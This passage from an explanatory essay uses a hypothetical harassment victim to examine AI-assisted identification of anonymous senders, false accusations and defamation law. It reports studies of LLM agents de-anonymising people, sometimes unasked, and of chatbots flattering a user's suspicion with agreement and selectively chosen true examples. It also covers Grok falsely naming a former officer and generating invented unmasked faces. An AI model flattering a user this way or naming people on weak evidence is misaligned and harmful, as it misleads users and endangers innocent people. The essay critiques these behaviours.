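| 100 (one in a hundred) | 45 | 0 or 1 | 99 | about 31% |
| 1 (one in 10,000) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 100 | under 1% |

The system is equally good in every row, as in the example of the investigator and the 100 schools. But when only one case in a hundred has a findable match, it names 45 people correctly and 99 innocent people in the cases without one.

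The Hacker News result can't be adjusted this way because the researchers tested the agent only on people who could be found, so its FPIR is unknown. The agent named an innocent person for about 7% of those people. If it did so equally often for people who couldn't be found, and only one case in ten had a findable match, its precision would fall from 90% to about 47%.

The researchers reply that a system can use a stricter threshold, so that it names fewer people and makes fewer mistakes. In one of the split-history tests, they included 5,000 Reddit users who had no match and calculated what would happen as matches became rarer. They found that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system could keep 90% precision and still identify about 9% of the users who had one.

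The principle is right, and anyone using such a system should prefer a strict threshold. But the figure for the case where one person in 10,000 has a match is much less certain than it looks. To reach 90% precision with 9% recall, the system could name someone for only about one in a million people who have no match. The test included 5,000 such people, so the calculation must use a threshold at which none of them got a name. A system that wrongly named one in 10,000 would also produce no false matches in that test more often than not, yet its precision would be about 8%. The researchers present the wider claim as a conjecture.

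For Hanna, π is the chance that the sender is someone the system could find, and she can't learn its value from any setting on the system.

### What a stated confidence is worth

A threshold works only if more confident matches are more likely to be correct. The simplest measure of confidence is how similar the best candidate is to the anonymous writer, but it works poorly. In the Reddit test with the 5,000 unmatched users, Lermen and colleagues ranked everyone by the similarity of their best candidate. The ranking was barely better than a random order at placing people with a real match above those without one.

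The researchers got better results by having an LLM compare proposed matches with one another. The LLM looked at two pairs of accounts at a time and picked the pair more likely to belong to one person. The researchers used thousands of these choices to rate every pair, much as chess players are rated from their games. When they compared Reddit histories at least a year apart, this method raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%.

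A tournament needs many competitors, so the researchers say this method is no use to someone who wants to identify a single person, as Hanna does. This may not matter much to her, because the tournament isn't always the best method. On the film data, it identified 0.7% of users at 99% precision, while giving each pair a separate confidence score identified 3.1%, though a stronger model produced the separate scores.

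Hanna could get a separate score for Joel, but she would have no solved cases like hers to compare it with. The researchers had thousands of cases with known answers, so they could check what share of the matches scoring above 0.9, for example, were correct. If a chatbot gives Joel 0.9, Hanna has only a match score, like The Blaze's 94%.

Wen and Li's October 2026 study shows that an LLM's stated confidence can be very useful but can also fail badly. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and had 15 model configurations try to name each person. For six of the configurations that could search the web, only 18 to 45% of the names they proposed were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names those models had given with "high" or "very high" confidence, 89 to 97% were correct.

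The same confidence labels corresponded to different levels of accuracy in other models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 97% of the answers it labeled "very high" confidence, but in only 44% of those it labeled "high". DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in 99% of its "very high" answers when it could search the web and in 55% when it couldn't. A user who had learned to trust that label could not have told from it that accuracy fell when search was switched off.

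All 822 interviews also described somebody with a web page, so the study shows how well confidence separates right names from wrong ones only when there is a right name to find. It didn't test how often the models would be highly confident about an innocent person when the right person has no web page.

Asking an AI system again is a poor way to check its answer. If Hanna asks three times and gets Joel each time, she has learned mostly that the system is consistent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that when identification attempts on 17 transcripts were repeated with three models, the runs disagreed in at most two cases, whether they took place on the same day or on different dates. But the participants never confirmed who they were, so a model could have repeated the same mistake.

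### "Who is this?" and "Is it my ex?"

Someone who receives anonymous abuse after a break-up will often want to ask a chatbot, "Is it my ex?" The system doesn't have to search to answer this, as it would for "Who is this?", but that doesn't necessarily make the question easier, because searching helped in the studies.

Before the matching pipeline checked a Hacker News account in its last step, it had already ranked that account above 89,000 others. An ex the victim has already settled on may fit the messages well, but the system has no other candidates to compare him with, and nothing in the question prompts it to look for any.

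The facts in abusive messages can also point to the wrong person because, unlike a blogger's posts, the messages are mostly about the victim rather than the writer. If they mention her new flat, her sister's illness and the bar where she works, her ex will fit all three details, but so will her sister, her flatmate and many of the bar's staff. A system that lists these details as matches has only found people who know the victim. Most of its information about the ex also comes from her, probably including descriptions of his temper and the worst things he ever said.

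If the system could search more widely, the open question might help a woman who suspects her ex. It could name a former colleague she had forgotten, or find that the account had posted about a city where her ex has never lived. Investigators could treat either as a lead, which she would miss by asking only about her ex.

No known study properly tests the closed question. Such a study would give an AI system anonymous abuse and a suspect chosen by the victim, include many cases where the suspect is innocent, and count how often the system agreed with the victim. The closest experiments are in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). In some of their cases, the AI agent starts with a named target, as it would if a victim suspected an ex. But every case contains a true link between the anonymous material and a real record, so the experiments can show whether a system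 misses a link and not whether it wrongly links an innocent person to the material.

The same researchers found that users may receive a name without asking for one. When the agents were given an ordinary analysis task and not asked to identify anyone, one model still linked the data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A victim who pastes in her messages and asks only for help understanding them could therefore be given the name of a suspect.

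Another of their tests shows why the agent with the highest success rate may not be the best one for an accuser. The agents had to find a person among 1,000 anonymous film-rating histories using two of that person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time. The researchers found that when Claude failed, it had often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 made more use of weak clues to choose between them. Using weak clues helped in this test because the right person was always among the 1,000. Claude's more cautious behaviour might have been better if the right person had been missing.

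AI systems may also explain away evidence that contradicts an identification. Wen and Li replaced identifying details in some interviews with plausible false ones. This halved the models' average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcript errors and carried on. That was sensible because the contradictions were false. But if Joel is innocent, a message sent while teachers had his phone is a true detail that contradicts the accusation, and a system that handles contradictions the same way might conclude that he had scheduled it.

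### When the system agrees with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with what its user believes. Researchers usually measure it by asking questions with known answers, adding a wrong opinion from the user, and seeing how the system's answers change.

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's stated incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1% between models. The user didn't have to give reasons. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert also made little difference, so the models were not simply deferring to someone who seemed to know more.

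Other tests found smaller effects. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who asked a model about a question and mentioned an answer. In the smallest model tested, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15%, and a right one raised it by up to 14.7%. The larger models' accuracy changed much less. If Hanna is right about Joel, her suggestion will probably lead a sycophantic system to agree with her, and its answer will be correct. But it would also have agreed if she were wrong, so she can't use its agreement to find out whether she is right.

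Suppose a chatbot agrees with a victim 95% of the time when her suspect is guilty and 63.7% of the time when he is innocent. Nobody has measured these rates for suspects, and the second is borrowed from *When Truth Is Overridden* only to show the size of the problem. If Joel starts with a 5% chance of being the sender, Bayes' rule raises that to about 7% after the chatbot agrees. Disagreement would be much more informative, lowering his chance to below 1%.

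Several studies suggest that the way Hanna would probably talk to a chatbot makes things worse:

- She would state her suspicion. *SWAY* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more so again when the statements were in the first person. "I think it's Joel" is both.
- She would come back to it over several days. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models gave in more often when the user expressed wrong opinions over several rounds than when the user did so once.
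- She might bring another chatbot's reasoning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of justifying a wrong answer. The most misleading by far was a mistaken answer that one of the models had itself produced earlier.

The last result is a reason to be careful with second opinions. If Hanna's friend pastes one chatbot's case against Joel into another, the second chatbot's agreement isn't independent, and the first one's argument may be the kind that misleads it.

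All these experiments used questions with settled answers, but the system could not have learned an answer to Hanna's question. That may make the system more vulnerable to a user's suggestion. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a model changes its answer only when the user's suggestion outweighs the model's confidence in that answer. A model may have high confidence about the capital of France, but its training data doesn't include who sent eleven messages to a girl at a school of 500. Some systems might instead decline to guess, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow. Only a test with suspects would show whether systems more often accept the user's suggestion or decline to guess.

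### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can mislead Hanna without stating anything false by picking examples that suit her theory. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines this effect.

A user who wants to learn about the world needs examples in the mix that the world actually produces. A sycophantic system instead draws examples from the mix one would expect if the user's belief were true. If the user takes these examples for an ordinary sample, even perfectly rational reasoning will make them surer of a wrong belief.

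Hanna's list of small habits shows how strong this effect can be. As before, a habit would fit the real sender 80% of the time, a fit doubles the odds that Joel is the sender, and a mismatch divides them by three. Suppose Joel is innocent and the starting probability that he is the sender is 5%. He could be compared with the sender on 50 habits, and 20 of them fit. Hanna asks the chatbot for ten habits.

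| How the chatbot picks ten habits | Fits | Mismatches | Chance that Joel is the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to all 50 | 4 | 6 | about 0.1% |
| In the proportion expected if Joel did it | 8 | 2 | about 60% |

Hanna could check all ten habits in the second row and find them accurate. The list also looks balanced, because it includes two that count against Joel. It misleads her because the chatbot left out 40 other habits.

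A well-written explanation can make this even harder to notice. People tend to notice gaps in a friend's argument when the friend hesitates or gets lost, but chatbots rarely do either. If Hanna had named Ben or Ana, a chatbot could have written an equally smooth case against them, but she would never see it. *SWAY* cites research in which sycophantic models made users more confident in their existing views without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth, much as extra facts did to Oskamp's judges.

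### Grok and the arrest of Henry Nowak

In December 2025 a man stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student in Southampton, and told police that he was himself the victim of a racist attack. Officers handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying. After a court convicted the killer of murder, Hampshire police released footage of the arrest but did not name the officers in it.

Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’* describes how thousands of social media users wrongly identified Christi Hill, a former Hampshire police officer, as one of the officers in footage of an arrest. She had left the force in April 2024, about 20 months before the arrest. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, also named her and a former colleague as the arresting officers. The association that represents Hampshire's police officers confirmed that neither was there.

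Hill told Full Fact that it began with a few posts using an old photograph of her, and there were thousands within four or five hours. She was particularly alarmed that people were using Grok as a "fact-checking tool". The police moved her to a safe location, according to Q Radio's *Ex police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest*.

It isn't clear whether her name appeared first in Grok's answers or in people's posts. If Grok took the name from posts on X, anyone who then asked it to check those posts got the same claim back in a more authoritative form. In Boston, people gave extra weight to the claim about Tripathi because they thought it came from the police scanner. A chatbot's answer can have the same effect because it looks like the result of an investigation. A user could have asked Grok where it got the name and looked at the source, and a search for when Hill had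 left the police might have settled the question.

Grok later posted that it had made an error. The admission may have helped Hill, but by itself it is weak evidence that Grok was wrong. *Locating Sycophancy* cites studies in which the question "Are you sure?" led chat models to abandon correct answers on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. Grok might therefore have admitted an error when challenged even if it had been right. Hill's leaving date and the association's statement show that it was wrong.

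Grok had made a similar mistake the previous summer, when it tagged an X account as belonging to a woman in a screenshot and wrote that she was celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found that the video in the screenshot appeared to have been on TikTok by 2021, four years before the floods. The tagged account seemed to have no connection with the woman. Grok had therefore probably got both the person and the event wrong, and a search for earlier copies of the video could have exposed the mistake about the event.

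### Faces that AI made up

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a US federal agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Within hours, fake pictures of the agent without his mask were circulating. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, traced them to Grok. X users had given it screenshots of a video and asked it to remove his mask. SpaceDaily reports that the real video doesn't show any of the agents unmasked.

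No software can recover the lower half of a face from a video that never recorded it. An image generator fills the gap with a mouth and chin that look natural below the visible eyes, but thousands of others would too. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* argues that the result is about as useful as a random photograph from the internet. That is slightly too harsh if the generated picture kept the agent's real eyes and forehead, but the original screenshot already showed those.

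Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details". He said an enhanced picture can be sharp and still be useless for identifying anyone. The sharpness makes it more dangerous than the grainy pictures of suspect two in Boston, which looked unreliable.

A name began to circulate along with the face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the name's origin was unclear, but by the next morning at least two men with that name were receiving abuse. One, a gun shop owner in Missouri, pointed out that he didn't live in Minnesota, didn't work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. The other was a newspaper publisher. Journalists soon identified the real agent, and the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*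 reports that his face did not match the generated one.

Even a perfect match to the invented part of the face would have been no evidence of identity. The generator drew the chin without any information about the agent's chin, so an innocent man was as likely to match it as the agent was, which in Bayes' rule is a likelihood ratio of 1. But a person comparing the picture with a Facebook photograph would naturally count a matching chin as further evidence.

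Later that month federal agents fatally shot a second person in Minneapolis, and somebody used AI to sharpen a still from video of the shooting. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the AI had removed an agent's head and hands and blended a leg into a gun on the ground. People still shared the image widely. A careful viewer can spot a missing head, but can't tell just by looking at an image that AI has given someone the wrong chin.

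## What happens to the wrongly named, and how sure an accuser should be

In February 2023 a customer at a pizza shop in Hatboro, Pennsylvania, insulted the owner for showing Spanish-language television. A video of her rant, in which she said she was a certified public accountant, spread on Reddit and TikTok. Before the police published her name, people online wrongly accused three other women, Candice Bogar, Sally Poppert and Tracey Gaida, whose only resemblance to her was that they were blonde accountants working in the same county.

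According to The Star's *A woman went on a racist rant in a US pizza shop*, a reprint of the Philadelphia Inquirer's report, Bogar believes that one TikTok account searched the staff lists of local accounting firms for middle-aged blonde women. She believes that whenever a name turned out to be wrong, the account pushed its followers on to the next.

Newspapers and courts mostly hear about the worst cases, which show how badly a false accusation can harm someone but not how often it does.

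### What a false accusation costs

Strangers began phoning Bogar after 4 am, a few hours after the TikTok account posted her work address, email address and phone number. In their messages, they called her a racist and said she deserved to lose her job. She was so worried about a break-in that she had the police search her office.

The fear can last much longer than the calls. In November 2022 Ashley Guillard, a TikTok creator in Texas, began accusing Rebecca Scofield, a history professor at the University of Idaho, of ordering the murders of four students. Scofield testified that she spent a night sitting at the end of her son's bed because his room was closest to an entrance, according to WRGA's *Idaho professor falsely accused of student murders by TikTok psychic reveals fear* (2026). More than three years after the first videos, she told a jury that they had caused her severe anxiety,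 post-traumatic stress disorder and intense nerve pain, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tarot TikToker must pay $10M to professor she accused in Moscow murders*.

Accusers often target relatives too, as they did with the Tripathis. Gaida said strangers had contacted her aunt, daughter, ex-husband and brother-in-law.

Publishing an address also creates a physical danger. *From Virtual to Violence*, a law review article by Murphy-Sterger, describes how it can lead to swatting, in which someone reports a fake emergency to send armed police to a target's home. In 2017 a gamer in Kansas dared a man to swat him and gave an address where he no longer lived. Police went there and shot dead the current resident, who had no part in the quarrel. Even an accuser who names the right person can put a stranger in danger by posting an old address.

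The accused may also lose work. Bogar's firm received more than 500 online reviews from people who had never been its clients, and she worried about taking on new ones during tax season. The firm that employed Poppert and Gaida fell to 1.8 stars on Facebook, which also affected their colleagues. Scofield stopped going to class and taught remotely. She said the effects on her health had made it hard to lead her department.

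Sometimes an accusation brings in the authorities. Shauni Kerkhoff says in her lawsuit that armed agents searched her home, and Brandon Klayme went to prison because of a mistyped username. The accountants dealt with the police as victims, but that still took time and caused worry. Bogar filed reports with the FBI and two police departments.

A false accusation also draws attention away from the real culprit. Bogar said she didn't want to distract from the racism that the shop owner's family had experienced, but the hunt already had. The pizza shop had to ask people to stop accusing innocent people, and the police issued two warnings. The problem may be worse when the attacker is anonymous. If Hanna's friends spend three weeks watching Joel, the real sender goes unwatched during that time.

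### Proving that you didn't do it

Bogar was in a fairly good position to clear herself, because anyone could compare her face with the one in the video. Her son, a lawyer, told the accuser on TikTok that she wasn't the woman. The accuser apparently accepted this, but then posted videos about Poppert and Gaida instead of asking whether the search was any good.

Scofield had to answer a much vaguer accusation. Guillard, who had never met her, claimed that tarot cards had revealed an affair between Scofield and one of the murdered students, and that Scofield had ordered the killings to hide it. Scofield was in Portland, Oregon, at the time of the murders, which would clear her of carrying them out but not of ordering them.

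Guillard also changed her accusation as the facts came in, so no arrest could have refuted it. In November 2022 she said Scofield had hired a particular person to commit the murders. That December, police arrested Bryan Kohberger, a student at another university, who pleaded guilty in 2025. By June 2023 Guillard was saying that Scofield had connected with Kohberger on the day of the murders. She later told the court that Scofield had framed Kohberger by planting a knife sheath.

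Joel could face the same problem. If Hanna says that he typed message four at 9:15 on Tuesday, he may be able to show that he was in a swimming lesson. But if she says only that he is "behind it", she can explain away any evidence he offers. She can say that he has a second phone if his is empty, or that a friend pressed send if he has an alibi.

Scofield could show that the accusation was very unlikely. She swore that she had never met, taught or known any of the victims. The university had no record of any of them taking her classes or exchanging messages with her. The police had said publicly that they did not believe she was involved. A determined accuser could reply that a secret affair leaves no university records, but a professor who never had an affair would have no such records either.

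### Why corrections reach fewer people

In September 2024 the New York Police Department posted a photograph of a 15-year-old boy and wrongly said he had fired a gun at a Brooklyn parade, where one person died and four were wounded. Amateurs then found the boy's social media accounts and sent him death threats. According to the boy, his mother and their lawyer, detectives told him at a meeting the following week that he was not a suspect (Offenhartz, 2025, *A 15-year-old went to a parade in Brooklyn*).

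The police removed the photograph from their accounts but did not announce that they had been wrong. When they raised the reward for information about the shooting that December, they didn't circulate the picture again, but many news outlets did, because nobody had officially told them that the boy was no longer a suspect. A senior official later urged some outlets to stop using it, but only off the record, so the outlets couldn't tell readers why they had removed it. By then the boy's family had lived outside the city for a time and he had missed weeks of school.

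Deleting a post doesn't remove the copies or correct the impression of people who have already seen the accusation. A public correction would have been much better, though still at a disadvantage. Readers can act on an accusation, for example by sharing a picture or helping to find the man in it, while a correction mostly embarrasses them, especially those who spread the accusation. In Boston, tweets spreading the rumour about Sunil Tripathi outnumbered corrections by about five to one.

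Some people see a correction and reject it. Guillard knew about the police statement clearing Scofield and about Kohberger's arrest, but she kept posting similar accusations until August 2025. By then anyone searching for Scofield's name could find nearly three years of videos.

### Suing one accuser

Scofield's lawyers sent Guillard letters telling her to stop, and when she didn't, Scofield sued her in December 2022. In *Scofield v. Guillard* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled without a trial that Guillard had defamed Scofield, because there was no genuine dispute about the facts. The law treats accusations of serious crime and professional misconduct as harmful in themselves, so Scofield did not have to prove a particular financial loss.

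Idaho law was unclear about who had the burden of proof. Some decisions require the accuser to show that the accusation was true, as in England, while the state's standard jury instructions require the person suing to show that it was false. Judge Raymond Patricco didn't have to choose between them, because Scofield had produced good evidence that the accusations were false. Guillard therefore needed to offer evidence that they were true, and she had only her tarot readings, which the judge said did not rest on any objectively verifiable facts. A court can help someone who can't completely prove a negative by requiring the accuser to answer solid evidence of innocence with more than a possibility.

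Guillard asked the judge to reconsider, saying that court papers in the murder case had confirmed details from her videos, including a dog in the house and the surviving housemates' fear. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff's Idaho Murder Libel Claim Continues to Beat Defendant's "Psychic Intuition"* (2025) quotes his reply of May 2025 that it was "hardly surprising" for some of her insights to match "banal aspects" of such a well-publicised crime. The dog would have been in the house whether or not Scofield was involved, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. Guillard also argued that nobody had proved her theory false. The judge answered that there was still no evidence for what she had said about Scofield.

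In February 2026 a jury in Boise took less than two hours to award Scofield $10 million, ten times what her lawyers had asked for in their closing statement. Of that, $2.5 million was compensation and $7.5 million was punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. Idaho law allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of outrageous conduct and an extremely harmful state of mind, so carelessness isn't enough. Guillard testified that she had believed everything she said. Either the jurors didn't believe her, or they thought sincerity didn't excuse continuing to accuse Scofield after the police statement and the arrest.

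Guillard appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Fixler reports in *TikTok psychic appeals $10 million federal jury award in Idaho murders* that she also asked Patricco to set the award aside, alleging that Scofield and her witnesses had lied. So Scofield may never receive the full amount.

### What defamation law can restore

The rulings gave Scofield a court's finding that the accusations were false, reached after the accuser had presented her side. A journalist or future employer who comes across the videos can read that finding. Compensation can pay for treatment and lost earnings. A court can sometimes also order the accuser to tell readers about the ruling, as the couple who libelled Matthew Garrett had to do on their own site.

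But all this comes late. Scofield waited more than three years for the jury's verdict. In another case, *Posey v. Bushnell* (Bevan, 2026), the Idaho Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $926,000 in compensation and $250,000 in punitive damages over a false claim that a drag performer had exposed himself in a public park in June 2022. That ruling came more than four years after the performance.

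Suing is also expensive. Scofield's lawyers asked the court to make Guillard pay about $164,000 in fees, but a plaintiff can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Money also can't give Scofield back the campus vigil for the murdered students, which she and her family missed because they were afraid of attracting attention. In October 2026, she wrote that the accusations had continued even after the real murderer was convicted.

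At least she had one main accuser, who used her own name and admitted making the videos, while Bogar had hundreds. Amy Landers, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Inquirer that people suing over posts often don't know who wrote them, and may be unable to reach the writers even if they do. A lawyer can ask a court to make the platform identify a poster, but this is expensive. If it cost $1,000 per reviewer, Bogar would spend $500,000 to identify 500 people, each of whom had caused only a small part of the damage.

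Many of the messages wouldn't count as defamation anyway, because "You deserve to be fired" is an opinion and a threat is a matter for the police. Suing TikTok instead would probably fail because of Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Scofield has criticised the law for leaving only individuals liable for falsehoods that a platform helped to spread.

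Some newer laws don't depend on a statement being false. Since 2021, people in Oregon have been able to sue over the publication of their personal information. Courts in Washington State and Ontario have recognised claims for online harassment, Ontario's in the case against Nadire Atas. Murphy-Sterger argues that other places should follow because the older kinds of claim are inadequate on their own. These laws could help someone whose address appeared next to an accusation, whether true or false, but Bogar would still have to find 500 people.

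### How sure is sure enough?

Since nobody can fully undo a public accusation, Hanna needs to decide beforehand how sure she must be. The answer depends on what would follow if she were right and if she were wrong. Let p be the probability that Joel is the sender, B the benefit of naming him if he is, and C the cost of naming him if he isn't. On average, naming him is worth:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

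This is above zero only when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If wrongly naming Joel would do nine times as much harm as rightly naming him would do good, Hanna needs to be more than 90% sure he is the attacker before she names him. At exactly 90%, the expected harm equals the expected good. Out of ten such accusations, nine would be right on average, and the wrong one would do as much harm as the other nine did good.

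Nine to one is close to the ratio given by William Blackstone, an 18th-century English judge, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we treat his ten to one as the value of C ÷ B, the threshold is about 91%.

Hanna can't measure B and C, and the threshold depends on them. It is 75% if the harm is three times the benefit, and about 97% if the harm is 30 times the benefit. Rare disasters can raise it considerably. If naming the wrong person online had one chance in 1,000 of leading to something 10,000 times as bad as B is good, that possibility alone would add ten times B to the harm.

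The benefit of naming Joel should include only what it would add to what Hanna could achieve without naming him. In Hatboro, the police had already identified the woman in the video when they warned people to leave the accountants alone, so even naming her correctly would have gained little by then. Repeating an accusation gains even less. The 400th person to post a false review of Bogar's firm told nobody anything new, but added to the harm.

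### Blocking, reporting, confronting, publishing and retaliating

The same evidence can justify one response and not another. The ratios below are invented, and anyone who disagrees can put in their own.

| What Hanna might do | Cost if Joel is innocent, compared with the benefit if he is the sender | How sure she needs to be |
|---|---|---|
| Block Joel's own account | one-twentieth | about 5% |
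| Give the school his name as a possibility | one-quarter | 20% |
| Confront him in private | twice | about 67% |
| Publish his name | nine times | 90% |
| Retaliate against him | no benefit to compare with | no level is enough |

Hanna can block the anonymous account without identifying a suspect. Blocking Joel's own account might hurt his feelings if he is innocent, but Hanna doesn't owe him a conversation.

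The harm from reporting him depends on what she says and what the school does with it. If she describes her evidence and admits her doubts, a teacher may only ask him a few questions. If she claims to be certain, the teacher may suspend him. Reporting a name to the police could do much more harm, given what happened to Klayme and to the boy in Brooklyn, so 20% may be too low for a police report.

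The one advantage of confronting Joel is that he might give an explanation that clears him. But if he is the sender, he might delete evidence or become more aggressive, so Hanna would gain less from being right. How she confronts him also matters, because a quiet question would harm an innocent boy much less than being surrounded in a corridor by five of her friends.

Retaliation might mean breaking into Joel's account or sending him abuse. Even if he is guilty, this would probably prolong the quarrel and get Hanna into trouble. When B is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100%, so no evidence would make retaliation worthwhile. If retaliating would leave her worse off even when she is right, it is a bad idea whoever the sender is.

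Here p has to be the actual probability that Hanna is right, which may be very different from how sure she feels. Suppose 100 people in her position each feel 90% sure and publish a name, but only 60 are right. If C is nine times B, the 60 correct names bring a benefit of 60 B and the 40 wrong ones do 360 B of harm. Stuart Oskamp's judges, who were right only about half as often as they thought, would have done even worse. The TikTok account in the Hatboro case named three women for something one person did, so at most one of the names could have been right.

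### When silence is dangerous too

Someone who waits until she is 90% sure may be harmed in the meantime. If Joel is the sender and his messages are turning into threats of violence, B should include the harm of saying nothing. Suppose Hanna has good reason to fear an attack tonight, and the benefit of acting is four times the harm of being wrong. The threshold then falls to 20%, and she could reasonably give the police Joel's name and ask for help to keep him away from her, even though he is probably innocent.

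This is a good argument for acting on weak evidence, but only in ways that would make her safer. A post naming Joel to 5,000 strangers wouldn't stop him from waiting for her at the bus stop, and it might provoke him. If someone else sent the messages, the post could leave her less safe, because her friends would be watching for the wrong person. Hanna can also warn other pupils about the messages and show them what to look for without saying who she thinks wrote them.

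### When institutions fail

Erick Louis, a Black content creator, told the Inquirer that exposing racists online is the only way most people of colour see justice. He said systems such as policing are "either not built to serve us or built to work against us". A victim who has gone to the police three times and heard nothing could reasonably take advice to report a fourth time as advice to give up.

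The formula can take this into account. Suppose the school would stop Joel nine times out of ten after a private report, if he is guilty. Publishing his name would then add only a tenth of B to what a report would achieve. With C still nine times B, Hanna would need to be about 99% sure before publishing. She would need to be about 95% sure if the school would stop him only half the time, and 90% sure if it never did anything. The school's failure to act therefore lowers the threshold, but not by much when the harm of a mistake is this large, and it doesn't make Joel any more likely to be the sender.

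Anyone who thinks a mistake does less harm, or that public exposure protects many future victims, will get a lower figure. Online campaigns have exposed people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol, but they have also shut down a Black-owned hair salon by mistake and confused an engineering professor with a far-right protester. Louis himself criticised creators who use anger about racism to build an audience.

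In Hatboro, people could show the public what had happened by sharing the video. The accountants suffered because somebody then added names to it. They too needed institutions that worked, as did the boy in Brooklyn, whose mother repeatedly asked the police to clear him publicly.

### Harm that an innocent person pays for

The hardest objection to answer is that Hanna has no right to make this calculation, because Joel would be the one harmed if she were wrong. The formula also has the disturbing consequence that, if every benefit counts, a large enough crowd could justify accusing almost anyone. Suppose 10,000 strangers would each enjoy seeing someone punished, and each one's enjoyment is worth a twentieth of Hanna's own benefit. Together they raise B about 500-fold, which lowers the threshold from 90% to about 2%.

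Leaving out the strangers' enjoyment would fix that example but wouldn't answer the objection. Most people would think it wrong to frame an innocent pupil even if doing so frightened the real sender into stopping, and they don't reach that view by adding up benefits.

On the other hand, refusing every risk to the innocent would leave victims with no help from anyone. Courts sometimes convict the wrong person, and even a careful report to a teacher sometimes gets an innocent pupil questioned.

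A more defensible rule would put some acts off limits however sure the accuser is, such as threatening someone, publishing a home address or contacting relatives. For other acts, it would require that the accused hear the evidence and have a chance to answer before anyone punishes them. The threshold would then help only in choosing among the remaining acts. The rule would also protect the guilty. Strangers should not phone Joel's mother at four in the morning even if he did send all eleven messages.

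## What a harassed person can do, and what AI assistants should do

Hanna can save the messages, make herself safer and report the abuse without deciding whether Joel is behind it. These steps work even if the sender is somebody she has never thought of. In a serious case, a court can also order a company to hand over its records of the anonymous account, which are usually better evidence than anything she could find herself.

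### Saving the messages

Anonymous accounts often disappear, and the evidence on them is lost. In the High Court case *AXB v CYD* (2025), a woman complained that a rapper, his mother and a YouTuber had wrongly accused her of running an anonymous Instagram account that attacked the rapper. She said she had messaged the account and somebody had replied that several people ran it. That reply might have helped her, but the account vanished and she had no copy. She supplied a transcript of only one of the videos she was suing over, the judge couldn't open her links to others, and she gave two dates for the same interview in her documents. The judge did not decide who ran the account, and he thought the case against her was reasonably arguable.

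In *Collier & Ors v Bennett* (2020), a High Court case, three people wanted to sue over tweets that an anonymous account had already removed from view. For one of them, the blogger David Collier, the judge had to work from what he called "trace elements", including search results that showed the first few words of a tweet and a screenshot in which only Collier's reply survived ("Not a racist, sorry"). Another claimant, the television presenter Rachel Riley, had no fragments at all.

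For each message, Hanna should keep:

- the original in the app if possible, and a screenshot that includes the messages around it
- the sender's exact username, copied electronically, and a link to the profile if there is one
- the date and time, with the time zone
- a note of when and how she saved it

Her notes should describe what happened and leave out her theory. An entry such as "11 March, 21:14, new account, mentions the chemistry lesson" is more useful to an investigator than "Joel again", which records only her suspicion. She should also keep any evidence that doesn't fit Joel, such as the message that arrived while his teachers had his phone. If a message contains a sexual image of someone under 18, she shouldn't copy or forward it, because that can be a crime. She can leave it where it is and tell the police.

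### Staying safe whoever the sender is

A safety plan shouldn't depend on having the right suspect. Avoiding Joel makes Hanna no safer if someone else is threatening her, but walking home with friends probably makes her safer whoever it is. She can also change her passwords, check which apps share her location, and agree with an adult what to do if the messages get worse. If she fears violence today, she should call the police before she saves or sorts anything.

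Hanna should confide in more than one person. In Beal City, the girl's mother was sending the texts, so if the girl had shared a plan only with her mother, the sender would have known all of it. Hanna has no reason to suspect her family, but it takes little effort to include a teacher or another adult outside her home and her circle of friends.

### Reporting the abuse

Hanna can report the account to the app without naming anyone. She should save her evidence first, because the company may not keep an account's records for long after it closes. In the High Court case *CTY v Google LLC* (2026), a claimant produced evidence that Google keeps information about a deleted account for only about two months after the holder asks for deletion. Hanna's school or the police can ask the company to preserve its records, and the police can then demand them.

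The evidence on how well reporting works is discouraging. In early 2022 the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales asked people about their experience of online abuse and received 534 responses (*The impact of online abuse*). About 62% had reported it to the police or an internet company, according to LBC's *Online abuse lasts at least two years for 22% of trolling victims*, and most of those who complained were unhappy with the response, according to Hooper's 2022 article of the same title. Companies usually sent an automatic reply that the abuse broke no rules. Police routinely told people to block the sender, according to the Irish Examiner's article, also of the same title. One person told the Commissioner that reporting seemed "more stressful and re-traumatising than the abuse itself".

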